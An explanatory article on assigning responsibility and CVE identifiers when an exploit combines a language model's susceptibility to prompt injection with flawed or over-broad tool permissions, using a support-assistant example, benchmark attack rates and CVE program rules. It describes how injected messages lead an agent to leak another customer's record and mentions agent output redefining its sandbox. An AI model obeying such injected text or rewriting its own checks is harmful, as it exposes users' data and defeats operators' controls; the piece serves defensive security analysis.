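# Assigning fault when a vulnerability spans a language model and its surrounding software

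## How can one exploit depend on both a language model and ordinary software?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts, fragment by fragment, what should come next. By itself it can only write, but developers can connect it to tools, which are pieces of ordinary software that the model can call, for example to search records, send mail or run code. A model that uses such tools in a loop, taking actions and responding to the results, is an agent. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) points out that the same words can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that is allowed to write to a database.

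Some attacks on agents, called combined exploits, need two failures. The model follows instructions in text it should have treated only as material to read, and the surrounding software then does something unsafe in response to the model's output, either because the software has a flaw or because someone gave the model too much permission. These exploits are hard to fit into the usual practice in computer security, which ties each flaw to a product and each product to a maker. Deciding which component was vulnerable determines who is told about the problem, who has to fix it, and who takes the blame if data has already been lost.

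### The layers and who controls them

Nearly every case involves a model provider, which trains a model or serves it to others, and an application developer, which builds a product around the model and chooses its tools and permissions. A deployed system usually also has parts that belong to other owners.

| Layer | What it contains | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers, set in training, that determine how the model continues a text | Model provider |
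| Provider's service and safety filters | The servers that run the model, the interface that outsiders call, and classifiers that block or divert some requests | Model provider |
| Framework or protocol | The code or shared convention that turns the model's output into a call to a tool | The framework's or protocol's authors, often a third party |
| Tools | The software that does the searching, sending or running | Each tool's maker, who may be the application developer or an outside supplier |
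| Application's permissions | Which tools the model may call, on which data and with whose credentials | Application developer |
| Customer's settings | Which accounts and documents to connect, and which actions need a person's approval | The organisation or person that deploys the product |

Makers of components are upstream of the developers who build them into products, and those developers are downstream.

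The same company usually owns the weights and the safety filters, but the two are separate. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The filters can also change which model answers. In its September 2026 system card (a provider's safety report on a model) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic explains that a blocking classifier can redirect a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of all runs in the coding scenarios of one security benchmark. A bug report may therefore name the right product without identifying the weights that produced the bad output.

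Who controls each part also depends on how the customer obtains the model. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language models delivered as cloud services, distinguishes four arrangements. With a public interface, the provider runs everything up to that interface, and the developer assembles the prompt from its own instructions, the user's input, retrieved documents and tool outputs. In a private deployment, which is common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. When a reseller stands between the provider and the developer, the customer cannot easily verify which model it is getting. In a decentralised deployment, different parties run different pieces of the model.

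Permissions are probably the hardest layer to get right in advance. Security engineers aim for least privilege, giving each component only the access its task requires. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and security firms, contrasts agents with Android apps. An app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can pick suitable permissions from a list, but an agent receives its task in everyday language, and the task can change halfway through. The paper assigns the job of setting the agent's permission policy to an authorised user, an administrator or the application developer. Text that the agent reads should never be able to widen the agent's permissions.

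### Why the model has no dependable boundary

A model receives all its text as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. Zhou and colleagues say the developer's instructions should carry the most authority, followed by the user's input and then third-party content such as web pages and tool outputs. They write that nothing enforces this ranking in current models.

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. A careless website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input as if the site had written it. The fix is to send the command and the input separately, so that the database never reads the input as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent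 fix, because a model only predicts the next token and has no separate category for commands. He instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and says designers should assume that an attacker who gets through has direct access to whatever tools the model can call.

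Providers train models to respect the ranking. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced a training dataset meant to make models put the most trusted instructions first. The resulting tendency to follow the ranking can be strong, but training does not enforce the ranking as a software check would.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that better training could not make a language model separate trusted from untrusted text without error. If the two sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in identifying a text's source from the model's internal representation of it is ½ × (1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations, which is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap at all. With a TV of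 0.98, the best possible classifier would still be wrong one time in a hundred. The error reaches zero only when there is no overlap, but a word like "write" enters the model as the same list of numbers whoever typed it.

The argument is weaker for later representations inside the model, where a word's representation soon absorbs its context, which might in principle reveal where the word came from. Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for these representations and do not derive it. They also argue that training covers a finite number of examples, while an attacker can re-encode the same request in endlessly many ways. Together, these arguments make a reasonable case that no one can guarantee separation inside the model, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often attacks will work. The theorem also doesn't apply to systems in which a program outside the model decides whether a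 tool call goes ahead.

Attacks now succeed much less often in tests. Gray Swan, a security firm, maintains a benchmark of attacks devised in public competitions. According to Anthropic, an attacker using it against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and that its fifteen-attempt figure on the Gray Swan benchmark was 2.0%. The Fable 5.1 system card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, put the figure for Opus 5 at 4.8%. These numbers depend heavily on which attacks are included in the test.

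Attack success rates depend even more on how hard the attacker tries. Gray Swan also built an automated attacker, trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, and then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Fable 5.1 followed an injected instruction at least once in 31 of the 40. When Anthropic switched on probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them, the count fell to 18, with the weights unchanged. Without the probes, Claude Sonnet 5 followed an injected instruction in only 7 scenarios, so a developer's choice of model matters too. Anthropic notes that the test favors the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the target so well and repeated attempts may give them away. Still, a tool's maker cannot safely rely on a boundary that fails in most scenarios under sustained attack. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that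 can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection means getting a model to treat text from an untrusted source as instructions. It is indirect when the text sits in a document, message or web page that the model reads. Jailbreaking means prompting a model so that it produces output its maker's safeguards were meant to prevent. Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, objects that people often use the two terms interchangeably. He defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that mixes trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model.

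Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who attacks whom, which matters for assigning fault. Research on jailbreaks assumes a malicious user and an honest provider, as Zhou and colleagues observe, while research on prompt injection assumes a malicious third party and an innocent user. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets what they asked for, and any harm is to the provider's policy or to other people. The victim of an indirect injection may only have asked for a summary of their inbox. The attacker doesn't have to pick a target either, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes reaches every agent that reads it. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. This makes them harder to catch by searching for suspicious phrases.

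Jailbreaks and prompt injections can overlap. A user can type an injection directly to override the developer's instructions, which makes the user the attacker and the developer the target. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat a jailbreak as one possible goal of an injection. They note that a jailbreak that would only produce forbidden text in a plain chatbot can cause an agent to send or delete something. A combined exploit can therefore start with text the user types or with an indirect injection, but indirect injection is the more natural route because it lets an outsider use someone else's permissions.

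### A support assistant in three variants

Security engineers distinguish between weaknesses, vulnerabilities and exploits. A weakness is a type of mistake, such as failing to check permissions. Under the definition used by the CVE Program, which gives publicly known flaws their standard identifiers, a product has a vulnerability when it contains at least one weakness and an attacker can use that to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is a working method of using one or more vulnerabilities to cause that harm. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "vulnerability" more broadly, for any weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a language model system. Their definition covers a bad combination of sound parts. It is much less clear whether the CVE Program's definition does, because it requires a mistake in a product.

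Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant, an agent that reads customer messages, looks up account records with one tool and sends replies with another. A model provider serves the model, an application developer built the assistant, a separate supplier wrote the lookup tool, and the retailer connected its accounts and deployed the assistant. The attacker is a customer who wants to see another customer's record.

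In variant A, the lookup tool accepts requests from the open internet and never checks whether the person asking has a right to the record. The attacker queries it directly. The weakness is a missing permission check, the vulnerability is that missing check in this tool, and the exploit is a single request. The records would be just as exposed if the retailer switched the assistant off.

In variant B, the tools' code has no errors, and every tool works as documented. The lookup tool accepts requests only from the assistant, which is documented as having permission to read any account because it serves all of them. The reply tool answers whoever wrote in. The attacker sends a message that the model treats as an instruction, the model fetches somebody else's record, and the reply tool sends it to the attacker. The harm occurs because the model follows the attacker's instruction and has permission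 to read every account. David C recommends a rule that would have prevented this: a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While handling the attacker's message, the assistant could then have opened only the attacker's own account.

In variant C, the documentation specifies that limit. The application gives the lookup tool the name of the customer who wrote the message, and the tool is supposed to return only that customer's record, but its code never checks that the requested name matches. The tool accepts calls only from the assistant, so an outsider can't exploit the missing check directly. The attacker has to inject an instruction that gets the model to request the wrong record, which the tool then returns. The attack would have failed if the model had ignored the instruction or if the tool had compared the two names.

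B and C are both combined exploits, but B relies on an unsafe permission and C on a flaw. An attacker may be unable to tell them apart, because the message, the lookup and the leaked reply can be identical. They differ in what the lookup tool's supplier had promised the tool would block.

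## If both parts are needed, on what grounds can one be called faulty?

In variants B and C of the support assistant, the attack needs both the model and the lookup tool, so calling only one of them faulty requires a reason beyond its involvement. The table applies four possible tests to the three variants.

| Test | Variant A: lookup tool open to the internet | Variant B: assistant may read every account | Variant C: promised check is missing |
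|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: does removing the part stop the attack? | Yes for the tool's flaw, no for the model | Yes for the model's susceptibility and for the permission | Yes for the model's susceptibility and for the missing check |
| Broken promise: which part violated a documented guarantee? | The lookup tool, at least by implication | No single part | The lookup tool |
| Repair: what change would reliably prevent the harm? | Adding the permission check | Narrowing the permission | Adding the promised check |
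| Cheapest prevention: who could have avoided the harm at least cost? | The tool's supplier | Probably the application developer | The tool's supplier |

### Necessity and broken promises

Necessity is enough to settle variant A, because the attacker doesn't go through the model at all.

In variant C, correcting either the model or the tool would stop the attack, so we can't decide which is at fault by asking which was necessary. Parts that nobody would blame were necessary too. The record would not have reached the attacker without the reply tool, and there would have been no record to fetch if the retailer hadn't connected its accounts.

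The broken-promise test does show which part is faulty in variant C, since the supplier documented a limit and the tool's code doesn't apply it. Variant A is nearly as easy, because people expect a tool that holds customer records to check who is asking, even if the supplier wrote nothing about access.

However, the lookup tools in variants B and C could contain identical code. One of them would be faulty only because of a sentence in the documentation, so a supplier could escape blame by deleting that sentence. Under a test that depends on promises, makers benefit from promising little, unless the industry also holds them to some unwritten promises.

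In variant B every part did what its maker said it would, but the application developer may still have broken a promise about the assistant as a whole. It did so if it told the retailer that customers could see only their own records. Model providers are harder to fault this way because they publish the rates at which attacks get through, which is nearly the opposite of guaranteeing that none will. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection. A vendor who made that claim would be at fault under this test the first time an injection worked.

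### The original confused deputy

Variant B has a precedent from the 1970s. The phrase "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers there used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and they could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare also let the compiler write to files in the compiler's directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

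Hardy concludes that the code that wrote the output was not to blame. It could not have refused every file outside the customer's own directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. A list of forbidden files would have needed a new entry whenever Tymshare added something sensitive. Hardy argues that the code was correct when its author wrote it and that "it became wrong" when Tymshare granted the extra permission. Noticing this in time would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

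The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, and no customer would have had one for the billing records.

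By Hardy's reasoning, variant B went wrong when the developer gave the assistant permission to read every account. David C's rule would similarly fix this by limiting each lookup to the customer's own authority. Hardy's compiler, once programmed to use the customer's authority for debugging output, would have done so every time. But if a developer let a language model choose between a customer's token and an all-accounts token, an injected instruction could influence the choice. The application therefore has to choose the token before the model reads the message.

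In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They related this to information flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input not influence protected data. This requirement concerns how data moves through a program. In variant B, someone who inspected only the lookup tool or only the reply tool would find nothing wrong.

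### NVIDIA's case for looking past the model

The chip maker NVIDIA's position would clear the model of fault in all three variants. In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA starts from the purpose of a CVE, which is to track a discrete flaw that somebody can fix. Model weights are a static file that other software loads and runs. NVIDIA argues that CVEs proposed for models usually concern one of three things: a flaw in the software around the model, tampering in the supply chain, or a statistical property such as memorising training data or being open to adversarial inputs. It does not count the statistical properties as vulnerabilities.

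NVIDIA's main analogy is blind SQL injection, in which an attacker sends crafted queries to a database to extract secret data one bit at a time. The database works as designed, and the vulnerability is in the application that let the attacker's queries reach it. NVIDIA thinks attacks on a running model, including jailbreaks, follow the same pattern, in which the model applies its parameters as trained and the application fails to control access or catch the hostile input.

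NVIDIA proposes two screening questions for anyone considering a CVE for a model:

- Did the model fail to perform its intended function when it ran, and did that failure break a security guarantee?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that a CVE ID would help users identify and fix it, or does it restate a class of attacks that works on all models?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in almost all cases. It makes one exception, for deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker slips malicious examples into the training data so that the model misbehaves when it encounters a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are then "a discrete, trackable artifact" that users can look for and replace. Even in this case, NVIDIA thinks that checking where data and weights came from is often the better tool.

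The question about intended function can't justify the exception for poisoning, because a poisoned model also applies its parameters as trained. If the intended function is only to compute an output from the weights, then no set of weights can fail, poisoned or not. If it is whatever the provider was trying to build, then a model that obeys a stranger's email has failed too, at least when its provider trained it to rank the developer's instructions above such text, as OpenAI has done. The exception therefore has to rest on whether susceptibility is unique to particular models, which researchers can measure.

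David C's argument against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection weakens NVIDIA's analogy, but not necessarily its conclusion. Faulting the application makes sense for SQL injection because the developer has a complete remedy in parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately. NVIDIA faults the application for not detecting or bounding adversarial queries. But detection is not an equivalent remedy because, as David C points out, a reworded attack gets past any list of known bad phrases. Marking outside text as data, for instance by wrapping it in tags, makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. An application developer therefore cannot clean a customer's message for a model as they could for a database.

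NVIDIA and David C largely agree on bounding, however. David C wants designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. Where the remaining risk is still too high, he suggests that the task may not suit a language model. Both leave the problem to the application developer, but David C's reason reflects much worse on the model's maker. NVIDIA thinks the model isn't broken, whereas he thinks nobody can fully fix it.

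NVIDIA's general rule also sits awkwardly with a CVE rule against deciding by type of technology.

### Are all models equally susceptible?

NVIDIA treats susceptibility as a property of machine learning systems in general. Gray Swan tested this in a large public competition organised with model makers and the British and American government AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one passage in a source the agent would read, such as an email, file or web page. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

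Participants broke every model, but some far more often than others. Their attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is 17 times as often. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Most of this gap seems to come from the models themselves. Participants could switch freely between models, so the effort was uneven, but the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and the success rate was not clearly related to the number of attackers.

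General ability doesn't explain the differences in susceptibility well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, little more than half the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and its training matter more. If so, providers' choices have a large effect on how susceptible their models are, even though all models have this problem.

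A later benchmark puts the same attacks to each model, which makes for a fairer comparison. It grew out of the competition and has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. Anthropic published these results in July 2026:

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
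| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The results call for some caution because Anthropic was grading its own models against its competitors'. But it tested the Claude models without their additional safeguards, while the other models ran on their public services, which may have included safeguards. Any effect of that difference would favour the competitors.

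Other tests also show differences between models, but they don't confirm the same ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports average success rates for indirect injection in OpenAI's own tests of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. That order is the reverse of the one in Anthropic's results, and the gaps are far smaller. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injection in agents, reports rates from 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with an average of 19.6%.

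Even the same model can have very different attack success rates in different settings. In Anthropic's July tests, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts when it was working on code and in 29.7% when it was using a web browser, in both cases with thinking on and without added safeguards. The attackers and the number of attempts differed between the tests, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Sonnet 5's rates in the same tests were 0.31% for code and 0.93% for the browser, so harder browser attacks cannot fully explain the gap for Mythos 5. Testers have started to pay more attention to the surrounding software. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a new Gray Swan bounty for injections against agents in the production software that runs them.

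NVIDIA is right that every model tested so far can fall to injection, but wrong if it means that they are all equally susceptible. The measurements would help a developer choose a model. Susceptibility would be hard to track with a CVE, though, because a CVE Record has to name affected products. It is hard to say where on a scale from 0.5% to 8.5% a model becomes "affected", especially when another set of attacks would rank the models differently.

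Individual attacks might be better candidates than overall rates. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, none of the attacks that had worked on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They published 95 attacks on Qwen that transferred to no closed model. These come closer to a model-specific flaw, although attacks on Qwen still worked between 25% and 64% of the time on other weak models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%. Oddly, under NVIDIA's uniqueness question, the weaker models would then qualify for CVEs more easily than the strongest one, whose failures nearly all the other models share.

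### What repeated attempts do to a model-side repair

A provider may not be able to resolve variants B and C by repairing the model alone. Suppose a model resists 98% of injection attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it resists 100 attempts in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that it fails at least once is about 87%. For the support assistant, one successful attempt is enough to leak a record.

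Making a model more resistant lowers an attacker's chance of success more slowly than one might hope. If the model resists 99% of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 99.8% resistance, the chance is 18%. To reduce it to 1%, the model would have to resist 99.99% of attempts. An attacker with a script can easily make 10,000 attempts, and keeping the chance at 1% over that many would require 99.9999% resistance.

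Independence is a strong assumption, though, and we can check it against several published results. The predictions below apply the same formula to the reported success rate per attempt. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rest come from Anthropic.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted chance of a success | Reported |
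|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67%, or 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, operating a graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66%, or 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 scenarios |

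The formula overestimates the risk in every case, and the error grows with the number of attempts. The last row shows why. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, and all of them came in one scenario, where the attacker succeeded roughly 7.5% of the time. The attacker never succeeded in the other thirteen. When some scenarios are much easier to break than others, using their average success rate overstates how many will eventually break. If half of all scenarios were immune and 4% of attempts succeeded in the other half, the average would still be 2%, but the chance of a break after 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would be 49%, not 87%.

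This is less comforting for a developer than it looks, because a developer runs one application and doesn't know whether it is among the immune ones. If it were in the weak half, the developer would face a risk of 98%.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so later ones may be better. In the competition, successes against several models began to rise faster after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be when participants found effective strategies and reused them. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Copies of a single message sent to many assistants are even less independent, since a text that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on many others.

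A better model still makes an attacker work harder. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 50 attempts on average at 98% resistance and 500 at 99.8%. David C notes that attackers will probably have to refine their approach, and that a developer who logs failed tool calls may catch them while they do. This kind of monitoring is much more useful with a resistant model than with a weak one, but the attacker may still succeed before anyone reads the logs. In variant C, a tool that compares the two names rejects the wrong record however many times the attacker tries.

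Besides retraining a model, providers can add safeguards in the software around it. Anthropic offers a mode that pairs its probes for injected text with a classifier that blocks dangerous-looking tool calls. In Anthropic's browser tests, with ten attempts per scenario, this mode cut the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 81 of 129 to one for Opus 4.8, and from 71 to none for Mythos 5. But the mode's classifiers can also make mistakes, and a classifier checking a routine account lookup may lack the information to detect that the account belongs to the wrong customer.

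### Who can repair it, and at what cost?

Under the repair test, the fault therefore appears to lie outside the model in both combined exploits. In variant C, once the supplier adds the comparison it had promised, attackers can no longer reach the records this way. The model is still as susceptible as before, and other tools may still be exposed to that weakness.

Variant B has no bug to fix, so repairing it means changing the design. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) describes a talk in which Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security organisation OWASP, covered two ways of thinking about such a change. One is Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. The other is a rule from Meta that an agent should have at most two of the three in any session that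 doesn't require human approval. The support assistant in variant B has all three. Its developer could limit its access to one customer's record or have a person approve each reply.

Fogel calls these ideas helpful but incomplete, and says that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three. He also describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands they needed, and others in which the agent's output redefined the sandbox meant to contain it. An application-side repair is only as reliable as its independence from the model, because a permission check that the model can rewrite offers little more protection than an instruction to behave.

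A more basic objection to the repair test is that being able to fix something isn't the same as being to blame for it. If blame always goes to the part that someone can repair, a provider that sells a component nobody can repair is never at fault and has less reason to improve it. The best reply seems to be that the limitation is publicly known. A developer who knows that a model may follow instructions in an email, and gives it every customer's records anyway, has made a choice that the provider did not. The reply is weaker if the provider played down the problem or sold the model for exactly this use.

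Cheapest prevention is a better guide to blame, because it compares what each party could reasonably have done beforehand. In variant C it clearly points to the supplier, who needed to write only one comparison. In variant B the developer could probably have limited lookups to the current customer cheaply, since the application already knows who wrote the message. The cost rises if the assistant needs to look across accounts, for example to investigate a disputed payment between two customers, and a narrow enough permission would leave no reason to have the assistant.

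Resistance in the model also has drawbacks. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the hardest models to take over, but its success rate on the user's own task fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the material it read contained an attack. An attacker who can't steal a record may still be able to stop the assistant from completing the user's task.

The answer could also change when one adds up the effort of prevention across the whole industry. One provider's improvement reaches every application that uses its model, while thousands of developers would each have to get their permissions right, and Fogel thinks most organisations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them. The history of SQL injection suggests that relying on each developer's diligence is slow. David C says those attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they were first described, and credits the later decline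 to better defaults and approaches that followed years of breaches. Application developers could have used parameterised queries all along, but many did so only once their tools made it easy. For variant B, the agent framework's developer may be able to prevent the problem with the least total effort, by making lookups run with the current customer's authority unless an application developer deliberately chooses otherwise.

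## What do the CVE rules say about a flaw with two causes?

The organisations that assign identifiers for the CVE Program decide whether a vulnerability exists, whether there is more than one, and which product each public record should name. They do not decide who is to blame for an attack, but for a combined exploit, naming a product comes close to assigning fault, because customers will check whether they use that product and expect its maker to repair it.

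These decisions follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), version 4.2.0, which took effect on 25 August 2026. In the rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" an option. Most of the rules on whether a vulnerability exists use "should", so two organisations can disagree about whether a flaw is a vulnerability while both comply with the rules.

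### How a flaw gets a CVE ID

A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation allowed to assign CVE IDs within an agreed scope. Many CNAs are software makers that cover their own products, while others are research groups, national response teams or bug bounty companies. A body called a Root oversees each group of CNAs, and a CNA of last resort handles flaws outside the other CNAs' scopes.

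The CNA with the most appropriate scope, usually the maker of the affected product, has a right of first refusal. Anyone who wants a CVE ID must give it the first chance to assign one. It should do so if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is public or soon will be. If it declines, the next step depends on whether the flaw is already public:

- If the flaw is public, the Root must decide whether it is a vulnerability. This applies when the CNA refuses, when it has announced in advance that it won't assign, and when it doesn't respond within 72 hours. A Root that finds a vulnerability then has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to have another CNA, or the CNA of last resort, assign an ID.
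- If the flaw is not public and the CNA thinks there is no vulnerability, the requester has to use the Program's dispute process.
- If the flaw is not public and the CNA accepts that it is a vulnerability but chooses not to assign an ID, nobody needs to open a dispute. A requester that is itself a CNA with suitable scope can assign the ID or ask a CNA of last resort to do so.

The last route was added in 2026. Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), every refusal over an unpublished flaw led to a dispute. The change probably won't help much with combined exploits, because a supplier is more likely to deny that its component is vulnerable than to admit it and withhold an ID. Another 2026 addition may matter more. A CNA now loses its right of first refusal if it accepts requests only on terms that interfere with assigning and publishing.

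Suppliers can still take a long time to decide. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe a vendor that did not at first consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA, acting for the researcher, took the dispute to MITRE, which is the Program's Secretariat and one of its top-level Roots. The second CNA eventually published the record, so a supplier's refusal is not final. The minutes also clarify that the 72 hours should start only after someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. That is hard to reconcile with the rules, which treat 72 hours of silence as a refusal, and the August revision did not change their wording. On the Board's reading, the 72 hours might never start for a combined exploit, because the dispute is over whether the component is vulnerable.

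Anyone can dispute a record after it is published, and a record marked as disputed must carry a tag and an explanation. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe a disagreement about records that stay disputed permanently. Some participants suggested that a group with several perspectives should make the final decision. Others preferred to show both sides and let users judge.

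### What counts as a vulnerability

The Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product. The second, which matters a great deal for combined exploits, is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon separates the two parts, and the rules don't explain whether a flaw has to satisfy both.

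Variants A and C satisfy both parts because each involves a missing check in the lookup tool. The second part also fits variant B well. The model's behaviour and the assistant's broad permission are conditions that together let one customer read another's record, and a retailer's policy can forbid this without being written down. The word "implicit" also makes it harder for a supplier to escape blame by deleting promises from its documentation, but a supplier can still do so by documenting that its tool will return any record the assistant requests.

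In Variant B, the decision also depends on who set the permission. CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, including defaults that are surprising, poorly documented or directly exploitable. They may make an exception for defaults that are both consistently well documented and widely known. They should not treat a well-documented change by an authorised user as a vulnerability. If the application developer shipped the assistant with access to every account, a CNA should therefore probably call that a vulnerability. It should not do so if the retailer knowingly widened the assistant's narrow default access, even though the attack and the leaked record would be the same. According to the rules, decisions about defaults may lead to more disputes than others.

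Getting past a safeguard does not normally count as a vulnerability in itself. Rule 4.1.6 applies to "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" and makes exceptions for a technique that is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific flaw in its implementation. An injection that gets past a provider's classifier would not by itself justify a CVE ID for the classifier. A provider could argue that training a model to resist injections is another imperfect mitigation, and that training which stops more than 99% of single attempts in tests is not fundamentally ineffective.

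But a mitigation protects against an underlying flaw, which may itself be a vulnerability. When an operating system makes memory errors harder to exploit, a way around that protection isn't necessarily a new vulnerability, but the memory error still is one. Similarly, rule 4.1.6 may mean that imperfect training isn't a vulnerability, while leaving open whether the model's failure to separate instructions from data is one.

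The 2024 version of this rule, then numbered 4.1.7, had a different exception, for a product that "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and fails. That exception might have applied to the vendors David C warns about, who claim to stop prompt injection. The new wording drops that example. However, its list of exceptions is open-ended, and CNAs can still consider whether an attack violated a product's claims.

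Other rules count against excluding models altogether. CNAs should assign CVE IDs whether or not a fix is available, so a provider has little basis for refusing one just because nobody knows how to make a model immune. Rule 4.2.3 also forbids CNAs from basing the decision solely on the type of technology, and gives artificial intelligence and machine learning as examples. Board members Art Manion and Kent Landfield discussed the 2024 rules' neutrality on technology in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the We Speak CVE podcast.

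NVIDIA's preference for naming frameworks and applications would break rule 4.2.3 if the only reason for not naming a model were that it is a model. The preference would comply if a CNA looked at each case and found that the model's behaviour didn't meet the definition. The rule may therefore change the reasons CNAs give for refusing more than how often they refuse.

CNAs may also recognise new types of vulnerability as technology and attitudes change. One example in the rules is protocols that send data unencrypted, which people used to accept and now often don't. Letting a model read strangers' messages while it has access to everyone's private data could likewise come to count as a vulnerability.

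### One supplier for everything

Suppose one company trained the model, built the assistant and the lookup tool, and is a CNA for all its products. In Variant A, the only vulnerability is the missing permission check, so the company should assign one CVE ID that names the lookup tool.

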